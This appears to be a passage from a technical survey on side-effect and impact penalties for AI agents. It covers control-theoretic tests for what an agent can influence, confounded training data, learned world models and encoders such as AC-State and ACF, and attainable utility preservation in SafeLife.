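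The results of tests that check one variable at a time do change. All three coordinates have a nonzero entry in some column, so the inputs can influence each of them. The arrow diagram gives the same result, because arrows run from the robot's position to both j and k. A designer using this list would exclude nothing, so the penalty would include the wind again. The result of the structural controllability test also changes. It classifies the system as controllable, because almost any other numbers in the same pattern of zeros would give a rank of 3.

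The wind is still there, and the robot still can't affect it. Subtracting the last equation from the one before gives

j′ − k′ = 0.9(j − k)

The right-hand side contains neither u nor p, and j − k is twice the wind. Lall's *Invariant subspaces* gives a test for finding such combinations without guessing. The designer looks for a row of weights ρ with ρB = 0 and ρA = μρ for some number μ. Here, ρ = (0, 1, −1) and μ = 0.9, which also gives the rate at which the wind weakens.

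The same problem arises in the hallway example, without any linear algebra. Suppose a designer records whether the door is open and whether the door "matches" the wind, meaning it is open when there is wind or closed when there is none. These two variables determine whether there is wind, so no information is lost. But pushing the door changes both, so the marking procedure classifies neither as exogenous.

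To avoid depending on the list, a designer can define exogenous features instead of exogenous variables. A feature φ is any function of the state, and it is exogenous if

p(φ′ | s, a) = p(φ′ | φ)

for every state and action. "Is it windy?" satisfies this in either description. The difficulty is finding all such features. In a model with a handful of states, one could try every way of grouping them, but ten states already have 115,975 groupings. In a linear system, a designer who needs only linear features can find them from the matrices.

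### What happens to the size of the penalty

An impact penalty also needs distances, and changing the coordinates can change them even when the list still contains the same information. In the earlier case, the wind starts at 10 and the robot's inputs move the cart by 1.

| Penalty on the final state | Recording p, c and w | Recording p, c + w and c − w |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline, all variables | 1.00 | 2.00 |
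| Starting-state baseline, all variables | 9.13 | 12.84 |
| Starting-state baseline, influenceable variables only | 6.42 | 12.84 |

Halving the penalty weight λ would not fix the first row. Leaving the robot one unit away from its baseline position incurs a penalty of 1 in both descriptions, so the second designer has made the penalty for moving the cart twice the penalty for moving the robot.

Relative reachability is less sensitive to the choice of representation, because renaming the states one for one does not affect which of them the agent can reach. The measure does change when a new description splits one state into several, for example by recording a vase's colour. Attainable utility preservation can stay the same under such a split if its auxiliary goals do not depend on the new detail. A goal that rewards having a vase in the room has the same value whether or not the description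 records colour, but a randomly drawn goal may reward only green vases and so depend on the split.

### Effects that the sensors miss

A description can also lose information. Control theorists write the sensor readings as y = Cx, where the matrix C determines what the sensors measure. A system is observable if the inputs and readings over some finite time are enough to work out its starting state. Chen gives a test that mirrors the one for controllability, in which the system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking the rows of C, CA, …, CA^{n−1} has rank n.

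Suppose the sensors report the robot and the wind but not the cart. The stacked rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.9), then (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.81). The cart's column contains only zeros, so the rank is 2, and no reading ever depends on where the cart is, even though the robot can influence the cart.

If the robot applies the inputs 1, 0 and −1, it moves the cart by 1 and returns to where it started. The final readings are the same as if it had done nothing, so the measured impact is 0. Taking the readings later gives the same result, because the cart stays where the robot left it and the sensors do not detect it. The agent gets this result without tampering with anything. If it can do its task either by pushing the cart or by parking one unit away from its starting position, a penalty on the final readings favours pushing the cart.

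What counts is whether the cart leaves a trace in the readings, and sensors can reveal more than they directly measure. A single sensor on the cart would make the whole system observable, because the cart's movements depend on the robot and the wind. But the inference is fragile. With no input and three successive readings y_0, y_1 and y_2, the wind at the start is

w = 50 · (2y_1 − y_0 − y_2)

An error of 0.01 in the middle reading therefore changes the inferred wind by 1.

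A designer who already knows A and B can calculate the hidden effect without a sensor, because the cart's displacement of 1 follows from the equations and the inputs. This isn't possible for a designer who learns the model from the readings. A model with only the robot and the wind predicts every reading perfectly, so no amount of data would show that it lacks a cart.

### Poisonous gas and air molecules

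The problem with the hidden cart is more serious when what's hidden is poisonous gas. If a robot's description of a room comes from a camera and the gas is invisible, opening the valve that releases it has a measured impact of zero.

Adding detail creates the opposite problem, which Naiff and Goel raised about atoms. If the state lists the position of every air molecule, about 2.5 × 10²⁵ per cubic metre, the vase will hardly affect a measure that weights all entries equally. Randomly drawn auxiliary goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air.

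Limiting the agent's perception to what people can see would remove the molecules, but also the gas. Limiting the measure to what the agent can influence would remove neither, because the robot can influence both. A coarser description, which designers also use to deal with chaos, has to merge the arrangements of air that make no difference to anyone while still separating clean air from poisoned air, and the transition function does not specify which differences matter to people.

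### Actions that predict the weather

When a designer learns the transition function from an agent's records, the agent's habits can distort the result. Suppose a robot closes the windows whenever it rains, and only then. If it is raining now, the chance of rain in an hour is 0.8, and if it is dry, the chance is 0.1. A designer who has records of the windows and the next hour's weather, but not of the present weather, will find rain after 80 per cent of closings and 10 per cent of the other hours, so the robot will seem to control the rain under the definition of influence.

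*Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) calls a dataset like this confounded because a latent state missing from the data affects both the actions and the outcomes, as can happen in medical records or driving logs. According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025), a planner can recover from such data only an average of the environment's behavior over the hidden contexts, not its behavior in each one, and that average depends on how the expert behaved.

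A little randomness in the robot's behaviour does not remove the bias. If the robot does the opposite of its rule in one hour out of ten, rain follows 67 per cent of closings and 14 per cent of the other hours. To remove it, the designer would have to know which actions were random and compare only those.

One precaution is to collect data with what *Agent-Controller Representations* (2022) calls an exo-free policy, which does not depend on the exogenous part of the state. A robot that closes the windows at set times would usually qualify. This may not be enough if exogenous variables affect the rest of the state. A robot that ignores the wind but reacts to an open door will still act more often on windy days, because the wind opens doors. The designer then has to compare actions taken with the door in the same position.

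An agent's habits can also change which variables a learned description keeps. *Bad Habits* (2023) uses the term "policy confounding" for when the agent's policy creates statistical links between state variables, making it possible to predict with fewer variables than the environment requires. If a robot always shuts the door in a wind and opens it in a calm, the door's position predicts the wind. An encoder, the learned function that turns observations into a state description, could then drop the wind and keep the door, and the resulting model would predict that opening the door brings calm weather.

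Recording the present weather fixes the first of these errors, but the designer may still be unable to tell whether the robot affects the rain. If the robot closes the windows in every rainy hour, the records contain no rainy hour with the windows open, so they are equally consistent with rain persisting by itself and with closed windows causing it.

### Recovering a hidden state up to rotation

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, worked out when data are enough to recover both a hidden state and the effects of actions on it. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will develop. In their setting the hidden state z follows linear dynamics, and the agent sees only an observation x, such as an image:

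z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + noise

x_t = g(z_t)

The function g is unknown and may be highly nonlinear, but it must be invertible, so no two states produce the same observation. The state and actions follow a joint normal distribution that doesn't change over time, and the hidden variables are uncorrelated and each have variance 1.

The learner trains an encoder h and a predictor F together, minimising the average of

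‖ h(x_{t+1}) − F(h(x_t), a_t) ‖²

It must also give the encoder's outputs a standard normal distribution, since otherwise it could make prediction trivial by mapping every image to the same point. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, every best solution has the form

h(x_t) = Q z_t

F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The learner therefore recovers the hidden state and the average effect of every action, except that it cannot tell which way the axes point. More data would not settle this. A standard normal distribution looks the same from every direction, so all rotations fit equally well.

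The first condition stops the encoder from choosing distorted versions of the hidden variables. If the present state and action predict 60 per cent of the variance in a variable's next value, they predict only 36 per cent for its square, and less for higher powers. The least predictable direction in the state must be more predictable than these distorted features, so that the encoder never does better by choosing one of them over a true feature. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, had used a similar argument for data without actions. They also showed that, among the worlds they considered, only normally distributed hidden variables guarantee linear recovery.

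Slow exogenous variables make this condition hard to meet. If a variable such as the season is 98 per cent predictable from one step to the next, every other direction must be more than 96 per cent predictable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell gradually as they crossed the limit.

The second condition concerns the agent's habits. Actions must vary in every direction even when the state is held fixed. If the agent always takes a = Kz, the data follow

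z_{t+1} = (A + BK) z_t + noise

and fix only the sum A + BK. Suppose z is the strength of the wind and the robot always closes a shutter by exactly that amount, so K = 1. If the wind keeps 0.9 of its strength at each step, the records fit A = 0.9 and B = 0, where the shutter does nothing. They fit A = 0 and B = 0.9 just as well, where the shutter creates the next hour's wind. The first puts the wind outside the robot's influence and the second puts it inside, and the predictions for the robot's usual behaviour are identical.

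Any random variation in the actions resolves this in principle, but weak variation provides weak evidence. If the actions vary around the usual response with standard deviation σ, some predictor has an excess error of δ on the usual actions and δ/σ² on a broader set, which is 25 times as large when σ = 0.2. Training need not produce that predictor, but a false effect of 0.1 on the wind would add only 0.0004 to the training error at that σ, so a learner could easily keep it. A rank test on the learned matrices would then count the wind as controllable, as it did with the noisy estimate earlier.

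Zhang and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional states observed through four kinds of distortion. With no variation in the actions, the model predicted the outcomes of the usual actions well but did badly on other actions, and it could not separate the effect of the state from the effect of the action. All of these improved as the actions varied more.

### What a rotation does to the scope

A definition that lists state variables by name fails when a rotation mixes those variables. If Q rotates the cart coordinate c and the wind coordinate w by 45 degrees, the learned coordinates are (c + w)/√2 and (c − w)/√2. Both combine the cart with the wind, so selecting coordinates can no longer count the cart and leave out the wind. A weight that makes the vase count ten times as much as a chair fails in the same way if the rotation mixes those two. Recovering separate factors from pixels requires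 further assumptions.

A scope defined by the reachable subspace does survive. The learned controllability matrix is Q times the true one, so the subspace rotates with the state vectors. Suppose the designer penalises only the length of the part of each deviation that lies within this subspace, and ignores the part at right angles to it. In the starting-state example, the cart has moved by 6.42 and the wind has dropped by 2.71. In the rotated coordinates these become changes of 2.62 and 6.46, but the part within the reachable subspace still has length 6.42.

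| Property | Same after any invertible linear change? | Same after a rotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the controllability matrix | Yes | Yes |
| Combinations that inputs cannot affect | Yes | Yes |
| Least input energy for a given physical change | Yes | Yes |
| Straight-line distance | No | Yes |
| Sum of the changes in each variable | No | No |
| List of influenceable variables | No | No |

Energy is in the third row because changing the coordinates that describe the results doesn't change the inputs. The split into two parts, however, stays the same only if the change of coordinates is a rotation. When c + 2w replaces c, the same calculation gives 1.00 instead of 6.42.

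Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the rotated coordinates gives the same plan and the same cost as planning in the true ones, provided the cost formula gives the same value after every rotation. A formula that omits the third variable does not meet this condition, because a rotation changes what the third variable represents. The designer therefore has to recompute the subspace from the learned matrices instead of fixing it in the cost formula.

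The theorem's hidden variables also differ slightly from the physical ones. The cart's position and the wind are usually correlated, so a designer must first combine and rescale them into uncorrelated variables. The part of the state within the reachable subspace is then whatever the exogenous features do not predict. This settles the choice between c and alternatives such as c + 2w, but the result depends on correlations in the training data, and so on how the agent behaved while collecting it.

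The theorem does not cover several earlier examples. A vase is either whole or broken, so its state is not normally distributed, and if it can't be mended, its only stationary distribution is the one in which it is always broken. The hidden cart example violates the theorem's requirement that no two states look alike. The predictor also learns only average outcomes, so it would miss an action that makes the outcome more variable without changing its average.

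### A check on trained models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define a property that does not depend on linear dynamics. They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Different states of the environment have different representations.
- Encoding a state and then predicting the effect of an action gives the same result as letting the action happen and encoding the new state.

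In the deterministic environments considered, a faithful model is an invertible rewriting of the environment, so the two have the same exogenous features.

They tested three well-known designs, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-jointed arm. None of the models was faithful. Some earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. On the cart and pole, predictions from images departed from the real trajectory within 0.6 seconds.

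Checking what a representation contains would not have revealed this. In a separate test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept the state description perfect and added noise only to the predicted dynamics. A decoder could still read off every state variable, but predictions and rewards both got worse. So even if a designer can read the door's position from a robot's internal state, the model may still fail to predict what moves the door.

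## Learning the influenceable part of the state from raw observations

A robot with a camera receives images, not a list of variables, so its designer must first train an encoder to turn the images into a state description. An encoder trained to reproduce every image will store a television in the background as well as the robot's arm. Several research groups therefore train encoders to predict each of the robot's actions from the images before and after it. Those images show which way the arm moved, and the television doesn't help with the prediction, so the encoder can leave the television out.

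These groups mainly wanted to make exploration and planning more efficient. For an impact measure, the encoder also has to keep information about everything the robot could damage, even if no task uses it.

### Inverse models

An inverse model predicts an action from the observations before and after it. The one-step version, which uses two consecutive observations, can confuse states that are far apart. Suppose an agent on a ring of six positions can go forward, go back or stay at each step, and an encoder gives opposite positions the same label: A for positions 1 and 4, B for 2 and 5, and C for 3 and 6. Going forward always changes the label from A to B, B to C or C to A, going back reverses these changes, and staying leaves the label unchanged. The labels are therefore enough to predict every action, so the training loss doesn't penalize the encoder for failing to separate position 1 from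 position 4.

The mistake appears when we look two steps ahead. From position 1, the agent can reach position 3 only by going forward twice, and position 6 only by going back once and staying once. Both positions are labeled C, so a model given only the labels cannot determine whether the agent's first action was forward.

In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) use a similar ring to argue for looking more than one step ahead. They saw the same fault with a real robot arm that moved between nine positions in a three-by-three grid. A one-step model merged the three positions in the middle row.

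### AC-State

Lamb and colleagues call their method Agent Control-Endogenous State discovery, or AC-State. It works as follows:

1. Let the agent act, for instance at random, and record its observations and actions.
2. Pick a time t and a gap k between 1 and some maximum K.
3. Train an encoder f and a predictor together to guess the action at time t from f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}) and k.
4. Among the encoders that allow the best guesses, choose the one with the fewest distinct outputs.
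5. Count how often each action leads from one output to another, which gives the transition probabilities.

The loss in step 3 is

−log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k)

The model predicts only the first action, not the whole sequence that leads to the later observation. Step 4 is an information bottleneck, without which an encoder that copied the entire image would do just as well. The implementation limits how much information can pass through the network, matches each result to the nearest entry in a list of learned codes, and adds the corresponding terms to the loss.

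The proof that AC-State recovers the influenceable state rests on several assumptions:

- The influenceable part has finitely many states and responds to actions deterministically.
- The exogenous part evolves by itself and never affects the influenceable part.
- The agent can get from any influenceable state to any other within D steps, a number called the diameter.
- No two states produce the same observation.
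- The agent's behaviour does not depend on the exogenous part, and it tries every action in every influenceable state.

The hallway example violates most of these assumptions. Wind moves the door, so the wind would have to belong to the influenceable part, where its randomness violates the first assumption. The agent cannot restore a broken vase, which violates the third. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded diameter excludes irreversible changes, such as a robot permanently damaging itself. They also say that the assumption of finitely many states makes the method impractical for a robot that handles several objects. Ten objects with ten possible positions each can be arranged in ten billion ways.

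The method worked well where the assumptions roughly held. For the robot arm, the team collected 14,000 images over six hours, with a television, flashing lights and people in the background. They then tested how well a second network could predict the arm's true position from each encoder's output.

| Method | Arm positions identified correctly | Error in the learned dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, which reproduces the image | 20.8% | 82.2% |
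| One-step inverse model | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |

In another experiment, nine agents moved at random through nine separate mazes that all appeared in the same image. AC-State received the actions of only one agent. From 3,000 samples, it recovered that agent's position almost perfectly and ignored the other eight. The mazes all looked alike, so the encoder could distinguish that agent from the others only by how the recorded actions affected its movement.

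The third experiment used images from real houses in the Matterport simulator. The simulator lets an agent tilt its camera, but the team tilted it at random and left the tilt out of the actions to predict, so AC-State discarded the tilt. An encoder trained on an incomplete list of actions will likewise discard real effects of the missing actions, and an impact measure built on it will not count those effects.

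A bottleneck that is too narrow also loses real states. In a maze with 68 true states, AC-State's learned dynamics had no error with 80 codes available, but 25.4 per cent error with only 50. Where the graph from step 5 is accurate, a designer could calculate relative reachability directly on it.

### When looking further ahead is not enough

Lamb and colleagues claimed that a maximum gap of K = D was enough. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives counterexamples. One has four states, which can stand for the stops of a delivery robot. From its dock, the robot starts either a long round through the corridor and the kitchen or a short round through the pantry. Once it leaves, its actions make no difference until it returns to the dock. The diameter D is 3.

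| Steps after leaving the dock | Where the robot can be |
|---|---|
| 1 | Corridor or pantry |
| 2 | Kitchen or dock |
| 3 | Dock, corridor or pantry |
| 4 | Dock, corridor, kitchen or pantry |

For any gap up to 3, the kitchen and the pantry are never both possible, so an encoder given the gap does not have to separate them, and AC-State with K = 3 merges the two rooms. After four steps the robot could be in either room, depending on which round it chose first, so it can influence which one it ends up in. Levine and colleagues prove that a gap of 2D² + D is always enough if the dynamics are not periodic. That is 21 steps here, although 4 are enough, and 20,100 steps for a diameter of 100. They also construct environments where the necessary gap grows with the square of D.

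AC-State fails at any gap when the dynamics are periodic. If both rounds have two stops, the robot returns to its dock every three steps regardless of its actions. The gap then determines whether the robot is at the first or second stop of a round, so the encoder can merge the two stops.

Levine and colleagues therefore add a forward model, which predicts the encoder's next output from its present output and the action:

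−log P(f(x_{t+1}) | f(x_t), a_t)

If the encoder merges the two stops, its next output is sometimes the same merged stop and sometimes the dock, and the forward model cannot predict which. The extra loss forces the encoder to separate the two stops. If this term is included, K is large enough, and the remaining assumptions hold, every encoder that minimises the total loss on unlimited data is correct.

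The forward model does not fix the first example, because the kitchen and the pantry both lead to the dock. It tests only whether the encoder's own outputs are predictable, so the encoder can still discard a variable that nothing else depends on.

The ring in the 2022 paper is not a true counterexample to one-step models by the standard in this proof. The agent cannot stay in place, so it alternates between odd and even positions whatever it does. Time alone determines which of two opposite positions it is in, so the smallest correct encoder should merge them. Adding the option to stay would make the ring a true counterexample.

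### A vase that the arm gives away

An encoder built to predict actions can omit a side effect if something else in the image already reveals the action. Suppose a robot either swings its arm out or keeps it in, with equal probability, and swinging it breaks a vase beyond repair. One step later, the arm's position shows which action the robot took. The vase adds nothing to the prediction, so the smallest one-step encoder leaves it out.

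Over two steps the vase does help. If it is standing at the start, the possible outcomes are:

| First action | Second action | Arm at the end | Vase at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Out | Out | Broken |
| Out | In | In | Broken |
| In | Out | Out | Broken |
| In | In | In | Standing |

A model guesses the first action correctly half the time when given only the arm, and 75 per cent of the time when also given the vase, because if the arm is drawn in and the vase is broken, the robot must have swung first. This higher accuracy would favor keeping the vase in the representation AC-State learns.

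That reason is weak if most of the data come from after the accident. A robot that acts at random breaks the vase within a few steps, and from then on the vase provides no information about the robot's actions. Suppose the designer occasionally replaces the vase, so that one recorded segment in 1,000 begins with it standing. Keeping the vase in the representation reduces the uncertainty about the first action by 0.0005 bits on average over two steps, while storing whether it is standing takes about 0.011 bits per image. The theoretical version of AC-State would still keep the vase, because it prioritises exact prediction over small size. The version that Lamb and colleagues trained adds the losses for prediction and size. If the sum gave stored bits and predicted bits equal weight, dropping the vase would lower the total loss.

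### Separating the variables

AC-State gives each influenceable state a single label, without separate variables for a door, a vase and an arm. A designer who wants to weight these objects differently needs such variables, but prediction alone cannot identify them when a rotation of the variables fits the data equally well. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026; preprint 2025) presents Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), which tries to recover these variables by using the fact that most actions affect few of them.

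Their example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. The lamp occasionally flickers or changes colour by itself. Comparing what happens after pressing the power switch with what happens after pressing nothing shows a difference only in whether the lamp is on. The same comparison for the other switch shows a difference only in the lamp's colour.

In symbols, let x be the image, s the true state and a_0 the no-op. If action a affects only variable j, then

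T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a_0) = T(s_j′ | s, a) / T(s_j′ | s, a_0)

The camera distorts both probabilities on the left by the same factor, which cancels. The variables that a does not affect follow the same dynamics in both cases, so they cancel too, leaving only variable j. Corcoll and colleagues' network makes a related comparison, but it subtracts predicted pixels and compares each action with an average over all actions.

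ACF learns these ratios by training classifiers to tell the transitions of one action from those of others, along with a forward and an inverse model. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that a sparse solution recovers every independently controllable variable, up to reordering and an invertible relabelling of each one, if each variable responds to at least one action in a way that differs enough from its natural behaviour. A solution is sparse if each action changes the dynamics of at most one learned variable compared with the no-op. They only conjecture that training leads to sparse solutions.

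This sparsity condition is a serious restriction for an impact measure. A robot that steps forward and knocks over a vase changes both its own position and the vase with one action. Many side effects happen this way, as a second effect of an action, and the theorem excludes them.

The Taxi experiment has a mild version of the problem, because a passenger changes position only by riding in the taxi. In FourRooms, an agent turns and walks through connected rooms, and in DoorKey it fetches a key to open a door. Grid2D is a simpler test where an agent moves in two dimensions. The scores below measure how well each learned variable predicts its matched true variable, after correcting for natural correlations, with 1 being a perfect score.

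| Environment | ACF | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Grid2D | 0.996 | 0.982 |
| FourRooms | 0.792 | 0.151 |
| Taxi | 0.635 | 0.532 |
| DoorKey | 0.494 | 0.402 |

The claim that ACF "recovers the ground-truth controllable factors" is too strong for the last two rows. In both, the confidence intervals of ACF and the competing method overlap. In DoorKey, the worst mix-up between a learned variable and the wrong true variable averaged 0.709, where 0 is ideal. The door's position, which the agent cannot change and ACF is not designed to isolate, may explain some of the shortfall. In a separate DoorKey test, removing the comparison with the no-op lowered the score only from 0.565 to 0.508, again with overlapping intervals. Removing the forward model lowered it to 0.199.

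In Taxi, planning with the learned variables worked better than with any other learned representation, though not as well as with variables an expert chose. However, ACF assumes that an action's effect is visible immediately, so it can miss delayed side effects.

### Side effects that happen by chance

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, returned to one-step inverse models and combined them with a forward model for continuous states and actions. They train the encoder to minimise

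forward error + λ · inverse error

where λ is the weight on the inverse model, not an impact penalty. In their simplest tests, the images show coloured dots. When the agent controlled one dot and another moved at random, the encoder used two dimensions, just enough for the controlled dot. With two independently controlled dots it used four.

The learned representation leaves out the random dot because the inverse model can recover the action without it and the forward model cannot predict it, so storing it would only add to the forward error. The loss also favours leaving out the vase in the hallway, even though the robot can influence it. The inverse model can recover the robot's action from the open door alone, and the vase's fall depends partly on chance, so storing the vase would also add to the forward error.

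The results on pushed objects also suggest some caution. In a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block, a second network could predict the agent's position from the output of the sensorimotor model's encoder with a score of 0.988 out of 1, but the block's orientation with only 0.882. With another encoder, whose loss does not involve predicting actions, the scores were 0.986 for position and 0.987 for orientation. In planning, the sensorimotor model did about as well as the other model on three tasks and better on the fourth, where it moved a cube successfully in 84 per cent of trials, compared with 59 per cent.

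Another test varied which movements of a triangle the agent could control. When the agent could not rotate the triangle, images reconstructed from the encoder's output showed a blurred blob with no orientation. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information unrelated to the training actions, which they consider a feature. For an impact measure, this becomes a fault as soon as the agent acquires a new action. The researchers also warn that a biased policy can make the encoder keep information about things the agent does not control, because those things happen to correlate with the agent's actions.

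### Actions inferred from video

Most video has no action labels. Latent action models infer a code z from two consecutive frames, then use z and the earlier frame to reconstruct the later one. Robotics researchers use these codes as substitutes for real action labels.

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the codes also contain exogenous changes. If a person walks through the background, the earlier frame doesn't show their new position, so the model can reconstruct the later frame accurately only if z contains that information. For linear models, the paper proves that every code that minimises the reconstruction error depends statistically on the new exogenous state, as long as exogenous changes vary in every direction of the observation space.

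They tested this on robot videos in two versions, with different robots making the same movements. They inferred z from the first robot's earlier frame and the second robot's later frame, then asked the model to predict what the first robot would do next. The predicted image looked like the second robot. Its similarity to the first robot's real next frame was 7.3 decibels lower than in normal use, but its similarity to the second robot's was only 1.9 decibels lower.

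A designer who treated z as the agent's action would hold the agent responsible for people walking past. z can also omit the agent's action, because its capacity is limited. Linear models of this kind keep the directions in which frames vary most. If the background contributes a variance of 4 in one direction, the action contributes 1 in another, and z is a single number, then z will describe the background and not the action. Lee and colleagues explain why several known remedies help, including image encoders that respond less to the background and training on a small number of real action labels. A designer who has the agent's own log can avoid the problem, because the log contains the agent's actions.

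### Harm that never occurred in training

All these methods learn what an agent can influence from what it did influence in the data. If a robot never touches a vase during training, the vase looks like an exogenous variable in the data, and an encoder with a bottleneck will tend to drop it. If it does, the measured impact will be zero when the robot later breaks the vase.

This can happen even with a large dataset. Suppose a robot acting at random has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting the vase at each step. A log of 14,000 steps, as long as the robot arm's, then has a 25 per cent chance of containing no collision. A trained agent may go near the vase much more often than the random one did. In one of the maze experiments, where some actions sent the agent back to the start, random behaviour reached at most a quarter of the states in 25,000 steps. Anything breakable in the rest of the maze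 would have been missing from the data.

Lamb and colleagues solved the maze by having the agent plan routes to states it had rarely seen, and the agent reached all of them. In a house, rarely seen states include ones with broken vases, so exploring this way would cause the damage that the impact measure is meant to prevent. The designer would have to run the exploration in a simulator or supply recordings of accidents.

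An impact measure should keep a variable when it is unclear whether the agent can influence it, because dropping a variable the agent can influence is the worse error. AC-State is instead biased toward dropping variables, since it selects the smallest encoder among those that predict actions equally well.

A designer could reverse this preference by starting with an encoder that keeps as much as possible and removing a feature only when there is strong evidence that actions do not affect it. The evidence would have to come from trials in which the agent could have caused harm, so images of the robot in another room would not count. For example, if the robot took an action beside the vase in about 3,000 trials without breaking it, the designer could be 95 per cent confident that the action breaks the vase less than once in 1,000 trials.

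### An impact penalty with a learned encoder

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a learned encoder in an impact penalty before most of these methods existed. It extended attainable utility preservation (AUP) from small gridworlds to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on their neighbours, and an agent earns points by creating or removing certain cells. The grid also contains fragile patterns of green cells, which the task reward ignores.

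SafeLife has billions of states, so the team could not assign each one a random auxiliary reward as in the earlier work. An agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder learned to compress each screen into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. A network then learned, over a million steps, how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action. Finally, a new agent trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty.

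The side-effect score compared where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been if nobody had interfered. A score of zero meant the agent had disturbed none of them. The table compares the AUP agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher |
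| Create cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

An agent with a simpler penalty, based on differences from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in two of the tasks without random cells, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, this agent usually wandered about and earned nothing. The starting-state baseline counted changes the agent had not caused, as it did with the sushi.

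It is not obvious why one number was enough. It cannot record each green pattern separately, and the autoencoder did not distinguish what the agent could influence from what it could not. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying patterns makes an agent less able to achieve many different goals, so almost any single goal would be enough to detect the loss. But replacing the autoencoder with a random projection of the screen reduced side effects by 48 per cent in the task with random cells and hardly at all in the task where the agent had to remove red cells.

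Giving the penalty more information often made it less effective. Encoders with more dimensions mostly led to more side effects, apparently because their auxiliary rewards were harder to learn. The penalty also performed poorly with four or eight auxiliary rewards. Side effects tended to increase when the agent trained on more environments, and with a high penalty weight the agent stopped moving. In the main comparison, the team tested the agents on the environments they had trained on.

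Only the auxiliary reward depended on screen images. The agent chose its actions using the game's internal grid, so the experiments did not test an agent that had to learn its whole state description. Overman and Bayati's later penalty does not need a state description if language models supply its scores.
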